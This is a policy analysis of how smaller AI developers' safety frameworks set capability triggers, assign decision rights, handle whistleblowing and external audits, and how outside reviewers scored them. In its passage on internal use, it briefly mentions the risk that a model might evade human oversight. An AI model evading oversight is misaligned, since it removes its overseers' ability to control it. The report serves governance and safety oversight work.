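Suppose each of these companies had a new model that could guide a biology student through growing a pathogen. Zhipu says it would report such a finding to a regulator and withhold the model. Samsung's developers would probably retrain the model or choose another, if their tests for toxicity and bias revealed the problem. IBM might find the problem when it screens for vulnerabilities. If MiniMax has kept its Chinese commitments, it should have someone responsible for deciding what to do. Any of them might act responsibly, and Zhipu might do better than a company with a longer public document.

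The Seoul signatories promised to set their thresholds for unacceptable risk in advance and publish them. Publication matters most when a company changes its policy. Naver's 2024 policy was public, so outsiders could see that the company later dropped loss of control from it. They could also criticise Anthropic in 2026 for giving up its published commitment to pause unilaterally. If Zhipu raised its threshold to release a model on time, nobody outside the company, except perhaps its regulator, would know.

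## Rules that postpone obligations until a model nears the frontier

Thorough testing for dangerous capabilities is expensive for a small company. The EU code, reproduced in full in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and testing methods. The testers should have qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years of experience, and they need engineers and computing power. At a start-up with a few dozen employees, testing for the code's four main risks could occupy much of the research staff for a month.

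The company would often learn little from this testing. If many stronger models are already available, an attacker has no reason to pick the weak one, and the tests will probably confirm what everyone expected. The money might do more good if spent on security or on faults that customers encounter. Leading developers also limit their testing. Anthropic's policy in February 2025 reserved full assessments for notably more capable models, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) covers ways to identify the training runs that warrant closer evaluation. The Forum also says that the timing of tests depends partly on how reversible a release is, so a company that publishes its weights, which it cannot recall, has less reason to wait.

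Postponing obligations is reasonable only if the developer will notice when it is no longer far behind the frontier. It therefore needs a trigger that is easy enough to check for every model. The four smaller signatories with frameworks each chose a different one.

### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What the developer compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | The model's test result with a number set in advance | Magic's 50% on LiveCodeBench |
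| Growth since the last review | Time passed, or the rise in performance or computing power | Naver's three months or sixfold increase |
| Models already assessed | The model's scores with those of a model known to be safe | G42's presumption that a weaker model is below the threshold |
| The company's own previous model | New test results with old ones | Cohere's "no significant regressions" |

Cohere requires more work before launch on any model that does worse than its predecessor. This rule works like a trigger, although Cohere did not write it to postpone anything.

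A fixed score is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, and it does not change as the rest of the industry advances.

A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before the run starts, so a rule based on growth in compute gives it time to book testers and improve its security. Such a rule also doesn't require anyone to predict which test will reveal a new danger.

The argument for comparing a model with others that someone has already assessed is that repeating the assessment for a weaker model wastes money. A comparison with the company's own previous model requires no knowledge of rivals' models and applies at every launch, however far the company is behind the frontier. The company also knows its own models much better than anyone else's, so it is less likely to overlook an important difference.

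### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft that a company can copy and fill in. It contains two sets of rules. The Pre-Frontier Measures apply immediately and consist mostly of cheap tests. The stricter Frontier Measures take effect as soon as any of these conditions fails:

- The model is below the General Capability Threshold, a set of limits on ordinary tests that keeps it behind the best models of early 2024.
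- The model is below the Pre-Hazard Thresholds, a set of limits on tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, such as genetic sequences.

METR left the limits blank for each company to fill in, but listed the results of well-known models and human experts beside them as a guide.

| Set of limits | Test | Reference scores |
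|---|---|---|
| General | MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | o1 91.8%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%, GPT-4o 85.7% |
| General | SimpleQA, short factual questions | o1 42.6%, GPT-4o 39.0%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%, o1-mini 7.6% |
| General | MATH, competition problems | GPT-4o 76.6%, Grok 2 76.1% |
| General | HumanEval, short programs | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Pre-hazard, weapons | ProtocolQA, laboratory procedures | Human expert 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
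| Pre-hazard, weapons | BioLP-Bench, laboratory procedures | Average expert 38.4%, o1 33%, GPT-4o 20% |
| Pre-hazard, cyberattacks | eyeballvul, finding flaws in software | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| Pre-hazard, AI research | LiveCodeBench, programming problems | Original Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

The Frontier Measures apply to a model if it reaches any one of the limits. This matters for models like o1-mini, which OpenAI designed for mathematics and programming and which would have looked far behind the frontier if judged by SimpleQA alone.

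METR recommends setting pre-hazard limits well below the reference scores, because simple tests are only rough proxies for dangerous abilities. By that standard, Magic's 50% trigger is too high. It is slightly above the 48.8% that the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, scored with one attempt at each problem. The comparison is approximate because METR's figure covers only problems from April and May 2024.

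The exclusion for biological data covers models that the other tests would miss. A model trained on genetic sequences might be poor at programming and general knowledge but still help an expert design a pathogen. If G42 trained such a model under METR's template, the Frontier Measures would apply however badly it did on the other tests. METR adds that biological design tools may need protections that the template does not cover.

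The template also requires the developer to forecast how much training compute would take a model past the limits. The developer does this by fitting "scaling laws", curves that relate a model's scores to its training compute. The chief executive and staff receive these forecasts, and an outside auditor receives the scores and forecasts every three to six months. The developer also publishes the scores with each release.

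### What happens when a model passes a limit

Under the Frontier Measures, testers look for tasks that any dangerous model could do but this model cannot. The model must still fail after the testers have fine-tuned it for the task, even a harmful one, and given it the best tools. The developer runs these tests on the first model that passes a limit, and on any later model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. It also repeats them at least every six months. Sometimes the testers can rule out a dangerous ability with less work, by comparing the model's general abilities with those of another model that has published evaluation results.

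METR's template therefore combines three of the four triggers. Reaching a fixed score starts the serious testing, growth determines when to repeat it, and comparison is an occasional shortcut.

The required protections depend on what the model can do. Before developing a model that could help a non-expert make chemical or biological weapons, the company needs enough security to stop most criminal groups and insiders from stealing the weights. Before releasing the model, it also needs safeguards that keep the model from meaningfully helping attackers. For a model that could automate AI research, the security has to withstand even the top-priority operations of state hackers, and the company needs a safety case before its own staff can use the model. The rule for cyberattacks is looser, in that the company studies whether the model could do catastrophic damage out of proportion to its benefits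 for defenders, and then considers restrictions.

The company must also write a safety case before each larger training run, arguing that the new model will not cross a dangerous threshold before the matching protections are in place. A third party must approve the safety case. If the company cannot confirm within four weeks of starting the evaluations that its security is adequate, it stops frontier development until it can. METR warns that this half of the template may be too weak for companies with the most advanced models.

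The template's main problem in 2026 is that its limits date from 2024. Judging from Microsoft's LiveCodeBench score in June, most serious new models would exceed them. A company adopting the template now would have to start with the Frontier Measures or choose higher limits. METR allows higher limits if a committee approves the change and the company publishes it with a justification. Magic's rule for raising its limit is stricter because it also requires public evidence of safety.

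### A worked example

Suppose a developer has just finished a full review of a model that scores 45% on a programming test. The best model in the world scores 50%, and its maker has shown that it is clearly below every danger threshold. Over the next year the developer triples its training compute and reaches 55%, while the best models reach 80%.

The new model triggers a fixed limit of 50% but not a rule based on a fourfold or sixfold rise in compute, although any scheduled reviews still go ahead. The result of a rule that compares it with already assessed models depends on which one the developer chooses. If the developer still uses the old model at 50%, the new model has passed it and needs full testing. If someone has since judged a model at 80% to be safe, the developer can use that one instead, and the new model is 25 points below it. The new model also doesn't trigger a rule like Cohere's,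 provided it refuses harmful requests as reliably as the old one.

The developer has fallen further behind the frontier, from 5 points to 25, while its model has become more capable. A relative trigger depends on the size of that gap, whereas a fixed score threshold depends on the model's own capability. Capability matters more when the risk is that the model helps an attacker with a weapon, because the steps the attacker has to complete are no harder than they were a year earlier.

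The second year starts with a review on 1 January. The developer finishes a model with five times as much compute on 1 March and another with five times as much again on 1 June, so compute has grown 25-fold in five months. The score is now 70%. Both new models need a review under a fourfold rule, but neither does under Naver's combination of a sixfold rule and quarterly reviews. The March increase is less than sixfold, the scheduled review on 1 April resets the baseline, and the June increase is also fivefold. The June model therefore waits for the scheduled review on 1 July.

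In September a new training method raises the score from 70% to 85% with no extra compute. This does not trigger a rule based on raw compute, but it might trigger one based on effective compute, which also counts better methods, if the developer works out how much compute the old method would have needed for the same result. A company with quarterly reviews would next review on 1 October, while one that reviewed its June model under METR's six-month rule could wait until December.

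| Trigger | 45% to 55%, compute tripled | Two fivefold rises in compute, score 70% | New method, score 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score of 50% | Fires | Already fired | Already fired |
| Fourfold rise in effective compute | No | Fires twice | Only if the developer counts the new method |
| Sixfold rise in raw compute, with quarterly reviews | Scheduled reviews only | Scheduled reviews only | Scheduled reviews only |
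| Safe reference model at 50% | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Safe reference model at 80% | No | No | Fires |
| No regression from the previous model | No | No | No |

The last row assumes that refusals and the other measured harms do not get worse. Over the whole period, the model goes from 45% to 85%, and a rule like Cohere's never requires a closer look.

### How the triggers fail

Public benchmarks leak into training data because people discuss the questions and answers online. If a developer's own model was trained on the answers, its score is too high and it reaches a fixed limit early. That mistake is fairly harmless unless the developer dismisses every high score as a leak. The mistake is dangerous when a rule compares a new model with a reference model that was trained on the answers, because the new model can score lower while being more capable, and the developer will presume that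 it is safe.

Saturation also makes comparisons between models less reliable, and it affects them more than it affects fixed limits. GPT-4o already scored 91% on HumanEval in 2024, so two models near the top of that test could differ greatly in ability and have almost the same score. A fixed limit has usually triggered its obligations by then, although a company that has passed it may be tempted to raise it.

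Growth rules fail when a model's ability rises without more compute. METR's reference scores include a likely example. GPT-4o scored 57.4% on ProtocolQA, and o1-preview, released four months later, scored 73.1%, about six points below a human expert. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, and measuring compute would not have captured what that method added. Most companies have not planned for such gains. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on how well they explain the way improvements after the main training run affect their assessments. Seven scored 10% or less, while Anthropic and Microsoft scored 50%.

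More frequent light tests would help. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for companies that follow the EU code, the developer runs quick tests each time effective compute doubles and after each phase of later training. It can also test before giving the model new tools or giving more staff access to it. The hypothetical developer above would have run four quick tests between January and June because of compute alone, and another in September for the new method.

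Relative triggers have a different weakness in that the permitted level can rise with the frontier. Stelling and colleagues point out that if one company lowers its standards, the baseline falls for everyone who measures against it. They cite Meta's critical threshold, which a model reaches only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat. A developer that is catching up could hardly ever reach such a threshold, since a stronger model could usually enable the same threat. Stelling and colleagues also report the Frontier Model Forum's defence that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a real problem for a company at the frontier, but a weaker excuse for one far behind, which can usually learn from the leaders' tests before its own models reach the same level.

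METR's later draft compares a company's model with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developers of those three models had each decided, as a precaution, that their model might have reached a dangerous level of biological ability. If the company's model scores similarly on biology tests, the company presumes that it has reached that level too, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, suggests otherwise. G42, by contrast, uses a comparison to presume that a model is safe. The draft's approach seems better for a smaller developer, because it takes a few days of testing and does not become more lenient as the best models improve.

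Any of these triggers can also fire too late. G42 gave itself about a year to put its safeguards in place. If a company needed that long and its scores rose by two points a month, it would have to set its trigger 24 points below the level it considered dangerous. If that level were 70%, a trigger at 50% would leave only ten months. A sudden gain like the 15 points in September would use up more than half of the 24-point margin.

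Forecasts are the usual remedy. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company has to explain its assumptions. None of the four smaller signatories made a comparable promise.

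### Similarly safe models under the EU code

Companies that follow the EU code's safety chapter can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Samwald and colleagues base this on proportionality and on the principle that a company need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate. A model qualifies separately for each risk, so a company could do less work on its biological weapons risk but not on its cyberattack risk.

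An older model can serve as the reference only if it meets three conditions. It must have been on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025, or have passed the code's full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about how the model works, what it can do and how its maker protects it. The code assumes this for the company's own models, and for other models if the company has the weights and everything else it would need for a full assessment. There must also be no other reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

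The new model then has to meet three tests. The company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on light benchmarks, both general and specific to the risk, must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The two models must also have no known differences, including in their safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The company also has to leave a margin for uncertainty.

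These conditions are stricter than G42's presumption, which depends on public benchmark scores. A company whose model matched a rival's scores but lacked the rival's filters could not call it similarly safe. The company would also struggle to use a closed model such as Claude as its reference, because it cannot see enough of how Anthropic built that model. The date condition is the weakest, since a model on sale before July 2025 can qualify without any assessment under the code.

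If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company does not need independent outside evaluators to assess it for that risk, before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the updated report otherwise due to the AI Office every six months. It still has to identify the risks, run the light benchmarks and justify the comparison in its report. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time for a closed model, and it does not help with an open-weight model because released weights cannot be recalled.

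The rule is narrow for a company that is catching up, such as Mistral. If Large 4 carries systemic risk, Mistral could compare it with one of its own earlier models, but Large 4 is almost certainly more capable than those. The Chinese open models that Mistral used for comparison came out after July 2025, so they would qualify only if their developers had completed the code's full assessment and reported to the AI Office.

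A separate, much broader exemption lifts the code's security duties against theft for any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable up to a point, because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. But the rule is purely relative, so each time a developer releases a stronger open-weight model, more closed models become exempt, whether or not the open release was safe.

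Under the code, even a start-up must assess its model if the model is highly capable. Small and medium-sized companies may put less detail in their reports and can ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

The code's most important concession for the Seoul signatories is that a company whose models are all similarly safe does not have to publish even a summary of its framework. The Seoul commitments contain no such exception, so a smaller signatory could comply fully with the European rules without keeping the promise it made in Seoul.

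## Who decides and who checks

A trigger works only if somebody reports the result and somebody else is willing to delay a launch because of it. In Seoul the companies promised to assign roles and sufficient resources, but they could choose the roles themselves. Among the four smaller signatories with frameworks, Cohere gave the decision to one scientist, Naver to a committee of directors and G42 to a committee of executives. Magic told its staff what to report but did not clearly say who approves a release.

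| | Cohere | Naver | G42 | Magic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief scientist | Board of directors or its risk management committee | Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of four executives | Board of directors for changes to the trigger; nobody named for releases |
| Does the decider also build models? | Probably | No | The chair does | Directors probably do not, apart from any founders among them |
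| Who can overrule the decision | The chief executive, presumably | Nobody in the company | Executive Leadership Committee | Unclear |
| Can staff report breaches under the framework? | No provision | No provision | Yes | No provision |

### Who can approve or stop a model

At Cohere, the chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a product is ready for customers, under authority delegated by the chief executive. The modelling team, which builds the models, also runs the last evaluation before launch. A chief scientist normally directs research, so the person who weighs the test results has probably also led the work being tested. Knowing the model well is an advantage, but Cohere's launch rule doesn't define a "significant" regression, and someone who has spent a year on a model has a strong incentive to judge a small decline insignificant.

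Cohere's framework assigns the decision to the chief scientist. The chief executive could presumably take it back, but the board of directors has no part in it. Customers are a partial check because they can run their own tests and decide not to use a model, but this does not constrain people who download the weights of Command A+. Joelle Pineau became chief AI officer after Cohere published the framework, and outsiders cannot tell how she and the chief scientist now divide the work.

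Of these companies, Naver most clearly separates the people who build AI systems from those who make the final decisions about risk. Under its 2024 framework, teams discussed risks at a Future AI Center, a working group chose which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee made the final decision. In March 2026 the company added an AI Safety Center under its chief corporate responsibility officer. Naver now describes three layers: product teams apply the framework, the AI Safety Center and the working group guide and support them, and the board decides.

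Naver has not published a rule for which issues must go to the board, so directors can stop a launch only if someone below them chooses to raise a concern. The safety centre is supposed to stay independent while it helps product teams comply, but Naver gives it no stated power to block a launch. No result in version 2.0 forbids a launch, so the directors have the authority to refuse one but no published standard for doing so.

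The four members of G42's governance board, according to its announcement, are Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; and Martin Edelman, the general counsel. Jackson leads the board and also runs Inception, which develops AI models and products, so he could end up judging Inception's work. O'Herlihy presumably reports to Jackson, so Trafton and Edelman are the most obviously independent members.

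The board reviews G42's most capable models, investigates possible breaches and passes serious ones to the Executive Leadership Committee, according to the text that METR quotes. Both bodies also receive detailed results of capability evaluations at least every six months. G42 did not spell out a power to veto a release, though one is probably implied. The leadership committee also approves changes to the framework, so the executives who run the business make the final decisions on both the rules and serious breaches of them. G42 defined the board's four seats by job title, so the arrangement survives if any member leaves.

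Magic promised its directors a quarterly report, as well as an immediate alert when a model passes the benchmark thresholds. A designated member of staff must tell them about the company's progress in implementing its policy and its models' current scores on the public and private benchmarks. These scores are useful because directors could see a model's score rise from 35% to 45% and ask whether the dangerous capability tests would be ready in time. But Magic's July and September 2026 models were about two months apart, so a new generation could arrive between reports. Magic did not name the person responsible, so outsiders would not know if the post fell vacant.

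The people who run Magic's tests also help to build its models. Magic's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evals* describes an evaluation team that supports pre-training, post-training and product, and whose results guide many of the company's most important decisions. This is efficient for a start-up, but the engineers whose scores could halt development are also working to raise those scores. Outsiders can check only the public benchmark, and only after a release.

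All four companies say much less about who approves a model for use by their own staff. Cohere's rule covers products for customers, and Naver's covers services. This gap matters most for Magic, which wants its models to do AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers some internal uses, where the danger is that a model might evade human oversight.

### How the leading companies divide the decision

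OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice or decide without it, but a safety committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. This is stronger than anything at Cohere or G42 because directors have the final say. It is also stronger than Naver's process in one respect, because a standing group examines the technical evidence before the decision.

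Under the policy Anthropic had in late 2025, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided together whether to approve a model. The officer's job was to reduce catastrophic risk by making sure the policy worked. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, received the decisions and the reports behind them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. An officer who approves models and also oversees compliance is partly checking their own work, much like the chair of G42's governance board.

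Google DeepMind has become less open about who reviews its decisions. In February 2025 it named three councils that could do so: one for the safety of artificial general intelligence, one for responsibility and safety, and one for trust and compliance. In the September 2025 version, it replaced the names with "appropriate governance function". Cohere's arrangement is weak, but Cohere does say which office is responsible.

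### Reporting a breach from inside

An employee may be the only person who knows that a company skipped a test. Anthropic promised to let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the responsible scaling officer, or to the directors if the complaint is about the officer, and to protect them from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

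G42 is the only one of the four smaller companies with a comparable provision, and Stelling and colleagues scored it 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, the same as Anthropic. The provision's weakness is that the governance board investigates the reports. An engineer at Inception who thought a model had not been given its biology tests would be complaining to a board led by Inception's chief executive. The passages METR quotes do not include a way to report concerns without involving the chair.

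Cohere, Naver and Magic scored 0% on whistleblowing. They may have general whistleblowing policies, but they did not connect those policies to their frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. Magic is based in San Francisco, but its training runs are probably too small for the law to apply.

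### Security tests, capability tests and compliance audits

Companies use "external review" to mean three different things: security tests, in which outsiders try to break into a system or steal a model; tests for dangerous capabilities; and audits of compliance. Only an audit checks whether the company follows its framework. A company can pass a security test with a very dangerous model, and a capability test of one model doesn't show whether the company tested its others.

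| Company | Outside security tests | Outside work on dangerous capabilities | Outside audit of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | No firm promise | Expert advice when G42 considers it appropriate | Every year |
| Cohere | Before significant releases | None promised | None |
| Naver | None promised | None promised; independent experts advise on safety evaluations of services | None |
| Magic | None promised | Experts help to design the tests | None |
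| Anthropic, late 2025 | Expected, but not firmly required | Experts contribute to assessments | About once a year, on procedure only |
| OpenAI | Required for models at the high level | When OpenAI judges it necessary and testers are available | None |

Cohere's penetration tests are a serious security measure. Its red teaming may include outsiders such as NIST, the American standards agency, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, but it does not target catastrophic capabilities. Before publishing its framework, Cohere had researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute review the text. Cohere's ISO 42001 certification is closer to an audit, but it would not show whether a particular model met the company's own launch rule.

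Naver's independent advisers could prevent a bad launch, but Naver decides when to consult them and whether to follow their advice. Magic's board, by contrast, must consult its outside advisers before raising the benchmark threshold, though they have no veto.

G42 made the strongest promise of the four. Its framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, commits to "annual external audits to verify compliance", separate from the yearly review of whether the framework is adequate. Finance Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's G42 unveils AI safety framework* also mentions regular internal audits. If G42 carries out these audits, it will have a check that OpenAI has not promised.

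However, the public might never see a critical finding, because none of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. The four smaller companies also scored 0% on having outsiders repeat their capability evaluations, compared with 50% for Anthropic and 25% for OpenAI.

An audit is also limited by the rules the auditor has to apply. An auditor at Cohere could confirm only that a model had passed the no-regression test, which a more dangerous model can also pass. Anthropic restricted its yearly review to whether it had followed procedure and excluded "substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that a safety report existed without judging whether its conclusion was right. The EU code goes further and requires companies to assess whether their framework is adequate, as well as whether they have followed it,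 at least every twelve months after a model goes on the market. But companies can do this assessment themselves.

### The governance scores

The table shows how Stelling and colleagues scored the written arrangements of the four smaller companies and four larger ones, with the median for all twelve companies in the study. The figures come from the study's detailed appendix. Some differ slightly from those in the main text, which gives 38% for G42's overall governance, for example.

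| Company | Risk executive | Oversight by a board committee | Internal audit | External audit | Staff can speak up | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 25% | 75% | 90% | 49% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 0% | 75% | 10% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% | 75% | 10% | 75% | 27% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 12% |
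| Magic | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 7% |
| Median of twelve | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 20% |

Only Anthropic had a dedicated risk executive. G42 got partial credit for its chief responsible AI officer. Cohere's 25% looks generous, because the study awarded it for delegating the decision to the chief scientist, who is not a risk officer in the usual sense. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, including Cohere, Magic and Naver, but also OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

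The overall figure can mislead. Naver, for example, matched OpenAI's 90% for oversight by directors but scored almost nothing on audits or on giving staff a way to object. Its directors depend on employees for information, and the 2024 framework did little to ensure that bad news reached them.

G42's second place is harder to interpret. Stelling and colleagues suggest that leading developers could learn from companies behind the frontier, but also that such companies may find it easy to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

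### Can a small company afford separate lines of control?

Banks usually separate the people who take risks from a risk department that challenges them, and have auditors check both. A start-up of forty people would struggle to copy this. Magic advertised its evaluation job at $200,000 to $550,000 a year. At that pay, a risk officer and an internal auditor would together cost $400,000 to $1.1 million a year, compared with about $4 million for one of Magic's largest recent training runs. Expertise is an even bigger problem than money, because the people in a small company who understand a model well enough to judge it are usually the people who built it. A separate risk officer would have to rely on what they said.

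This is a good argument against requiring every developer to have an audit department. The EU code likewise gives internal and external auditors a role only "if available". But the argument fits Magic much better than the other three, since Naver and G42 are large businesses and Cohere could pay for a risk officer. Size also does not explain the scores well, because Google DeepMind and Meta both scored below the median.

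Many of the missing arrangements would take few resources. Cohere could have someone outside the modelling team sign off on each release. Naver could publish a list of findings that must go to the board. A company could also let employees write to a director, which requires no new science of evaluation. Stelling and colleagues found that the median company fell further short of the best existing practice in governance than in any other area they scored. They think this may be because AI companies have not adopted methods that already exist in other industries.

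For a company of Magic's size, outsiders can do some of the work of a risk department. Under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, an outside auditor receives test scores every three to six months, and reviewing them should take far less time than a permanent job. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays is not fully independent and will see only what the company provides. But Magic's directors currently learn about the policy from a member of its staff, and an auditor could give them a second source by confirming that the engineers had run the benchmarks on every new model and reported the results.

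## How outside reviewers assessed the frameworks

The table compares the date each company first published its framework with the deadline, the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025.

| Company | First publication | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | About 17 months early |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Nearly 14 months early |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 269 days early |
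| Naver | 17 June 2024 | 238 days early |
| Magic | By November 2024 | At least ten weeks early |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | 4 days early |
| IBM (summary of existing rules only) | 7 February 2025 | 3 days early |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | 1 day late |
| Samsung (on-device AI only) | By March 2025 | Unclear |
| Mistral, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Inflection | None found | Missed |

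Cohere published its framework before the summit ended, so it was late only on the strictest reading of the deadline. METR listed the same twelve companies as having frameworks in March and December 2025, which means none of the other signatories published one in the ten months after the summit.

Naver published its framework nearly eight months before the deadline but set no capability thresholds. G42's framework, published four days before the deadline, was much fuller.

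### Which parts the frameworks contain

In March 2025, METR made the simplest comparison of the texts, recording only which of nine elements each framework contained.

| Company | Elements found | Missing elements |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
| Meta | 8 | Timetable for evaluations |
| Amazon | 8 | Condition for halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Condition for halting deployment; drawing out full abilities in tests |
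| Naver | 5 | Capability thresholds; security of weights; condition for halting development; drawing out full abilities |
| xAI | 5 | Both halting conditions; drawing out full abilities; accountability |
| Cohere | 3 | Capability thresholds; deployment mitigations; both halting conditions; drawing out full abilities; timetable for evaluations |
| Nvidia | 3 | Capability thresholds; both halting conditions; drawing out full abilities; timetable for evaluations; accountability |

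The list favours the leading companies. METR drew it up in August 2024 from the elements that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks had in common, then looked for those elements in the nine newer frameworks. The original three therefore have all nine elements, and a company that approaches risk differently loses points for any it lacks and gets no credit for what it does instead.

The count also doesn't measure how strong each commitment is. Google's tentative wording about holding back a dangerous model and G42's firmer promise both counted as a halting condition. A company could get credit for another element by adding one weak sentence. METR warned that some of the policies differ substantially and presented the comparison as a description of current practice, not a ranking.

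Reviewers have to use judgement even when answering a yes-or-no question about a framework. For example, METR found three elements in Cohere's framework in March 2025 and four in December, although Cohere does not appear to have revised the text in between.

### Grades for keeping the promise

The Midas Project used its Seoul Commitment Tracker, announced nine days after the summit opened, to assess whether the companies had done what they promised. It gave letter grades to the sixteen original signatories, which excluded Magic because it joined later. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments.

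*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, divides the ten companies that had not fully met the commitments into four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short. The other six companies had fully met the commitments, but none of them got a grade above B-. The Midas Project evidently thought a company could keep its promise with a mediocre framework. It found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

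The Midas Project's announcement gave only Anthropic's letter grade and left the others to the tracker's web page, so it doesn't show how Naver, Cohere and G42 did. The totals include six failing grades, and six of the original signatories had no framework for severe risks: Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM and Samsung. If those are the six that failed, Naver, Cohere and G42 each got between a D- and a B-.

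Meta and xAI are also among the ten. If both partly complied, two places in that group remain. Cohere and Naver are the most likely to fill them, since neither set capability thresholds, but this is an inference from the totals, not a published result.

### How detailed and firm the promises are

Stelling and colleagues examined the twelve frameworks much more closely in December 2025. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each company on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention the subject to 100% if it met the highest possible standard. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first and two others checked their work. The team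 published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

| Company | Total | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% |
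| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 51% | 47% | 28% | 54% |

The last row shows the score for a hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion. That score is only 51%, so these figures aren't comparable to exam marks. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say low scores may be natural in such a young field. The comparison between companies is more informative, and Magic, Naver and Cohere have the three lowest scores.

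The order within the bottom three matters less. Raising a score from 10% to 25% on a criterion of average weight adds about a quarter of a point to the total, so Magic's one-point lead over Naver equals four or five such increases across 65 criteria. Reasonable scorers could easily disagree about that many.

G42's third place depends heavily on its governance score. It averages about 20% on the other three groups, which would put it fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind as well as the two leaders. It would still be far ahead of the other smaller signatories.

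### No company says how much risk it will accept

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept. Unlike a capability threshold, risk tolerance describes how much risk may remain after the company has added its protections. To give an invented example, a company might say it accepts no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an attack that kills a thousand people.

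Stelling and colleagues want companies to choose their safeguards based on how much risk they will tolerate. A company would model how an attack could happen, then set paired thresholds: if an AI system reaches a certain level of ability, its safeguards must reach a certain strength. The modelling should show that a system with those safeguards stays within the company's risk tolerance.

G42's framework is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how much risk the company will accept. Once a model crosses the biological threshold, a determined user must not be able to get weapons advice "reliably". If red-teamers succeed in one attempt out of 200, two honest engineers could disagree about whether the model meets that standard, because the answer depends on how many people will try, how much the advice would help them and how much risk G42 will accept.

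Cohere's objection to capability thresholds is more convincing here, because nobody can measure the chance of an attack directly. However, Stelling and colleagues also accept a risk tolerance expressed in words, such as a description of a scenario the company will not allow, and none of the companies did well even by that standard. Anthropic and OpenAI also scored below 25%, so the whole industry shares this weakness, and it is a poor reason to single out the smaller signatories.

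### What a study of texts cannot detect

Stelling and colleagues assumed that each company would do what its framework said. They cite xAI as an example of why this assumption is risky. The company had promised to share evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework also included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

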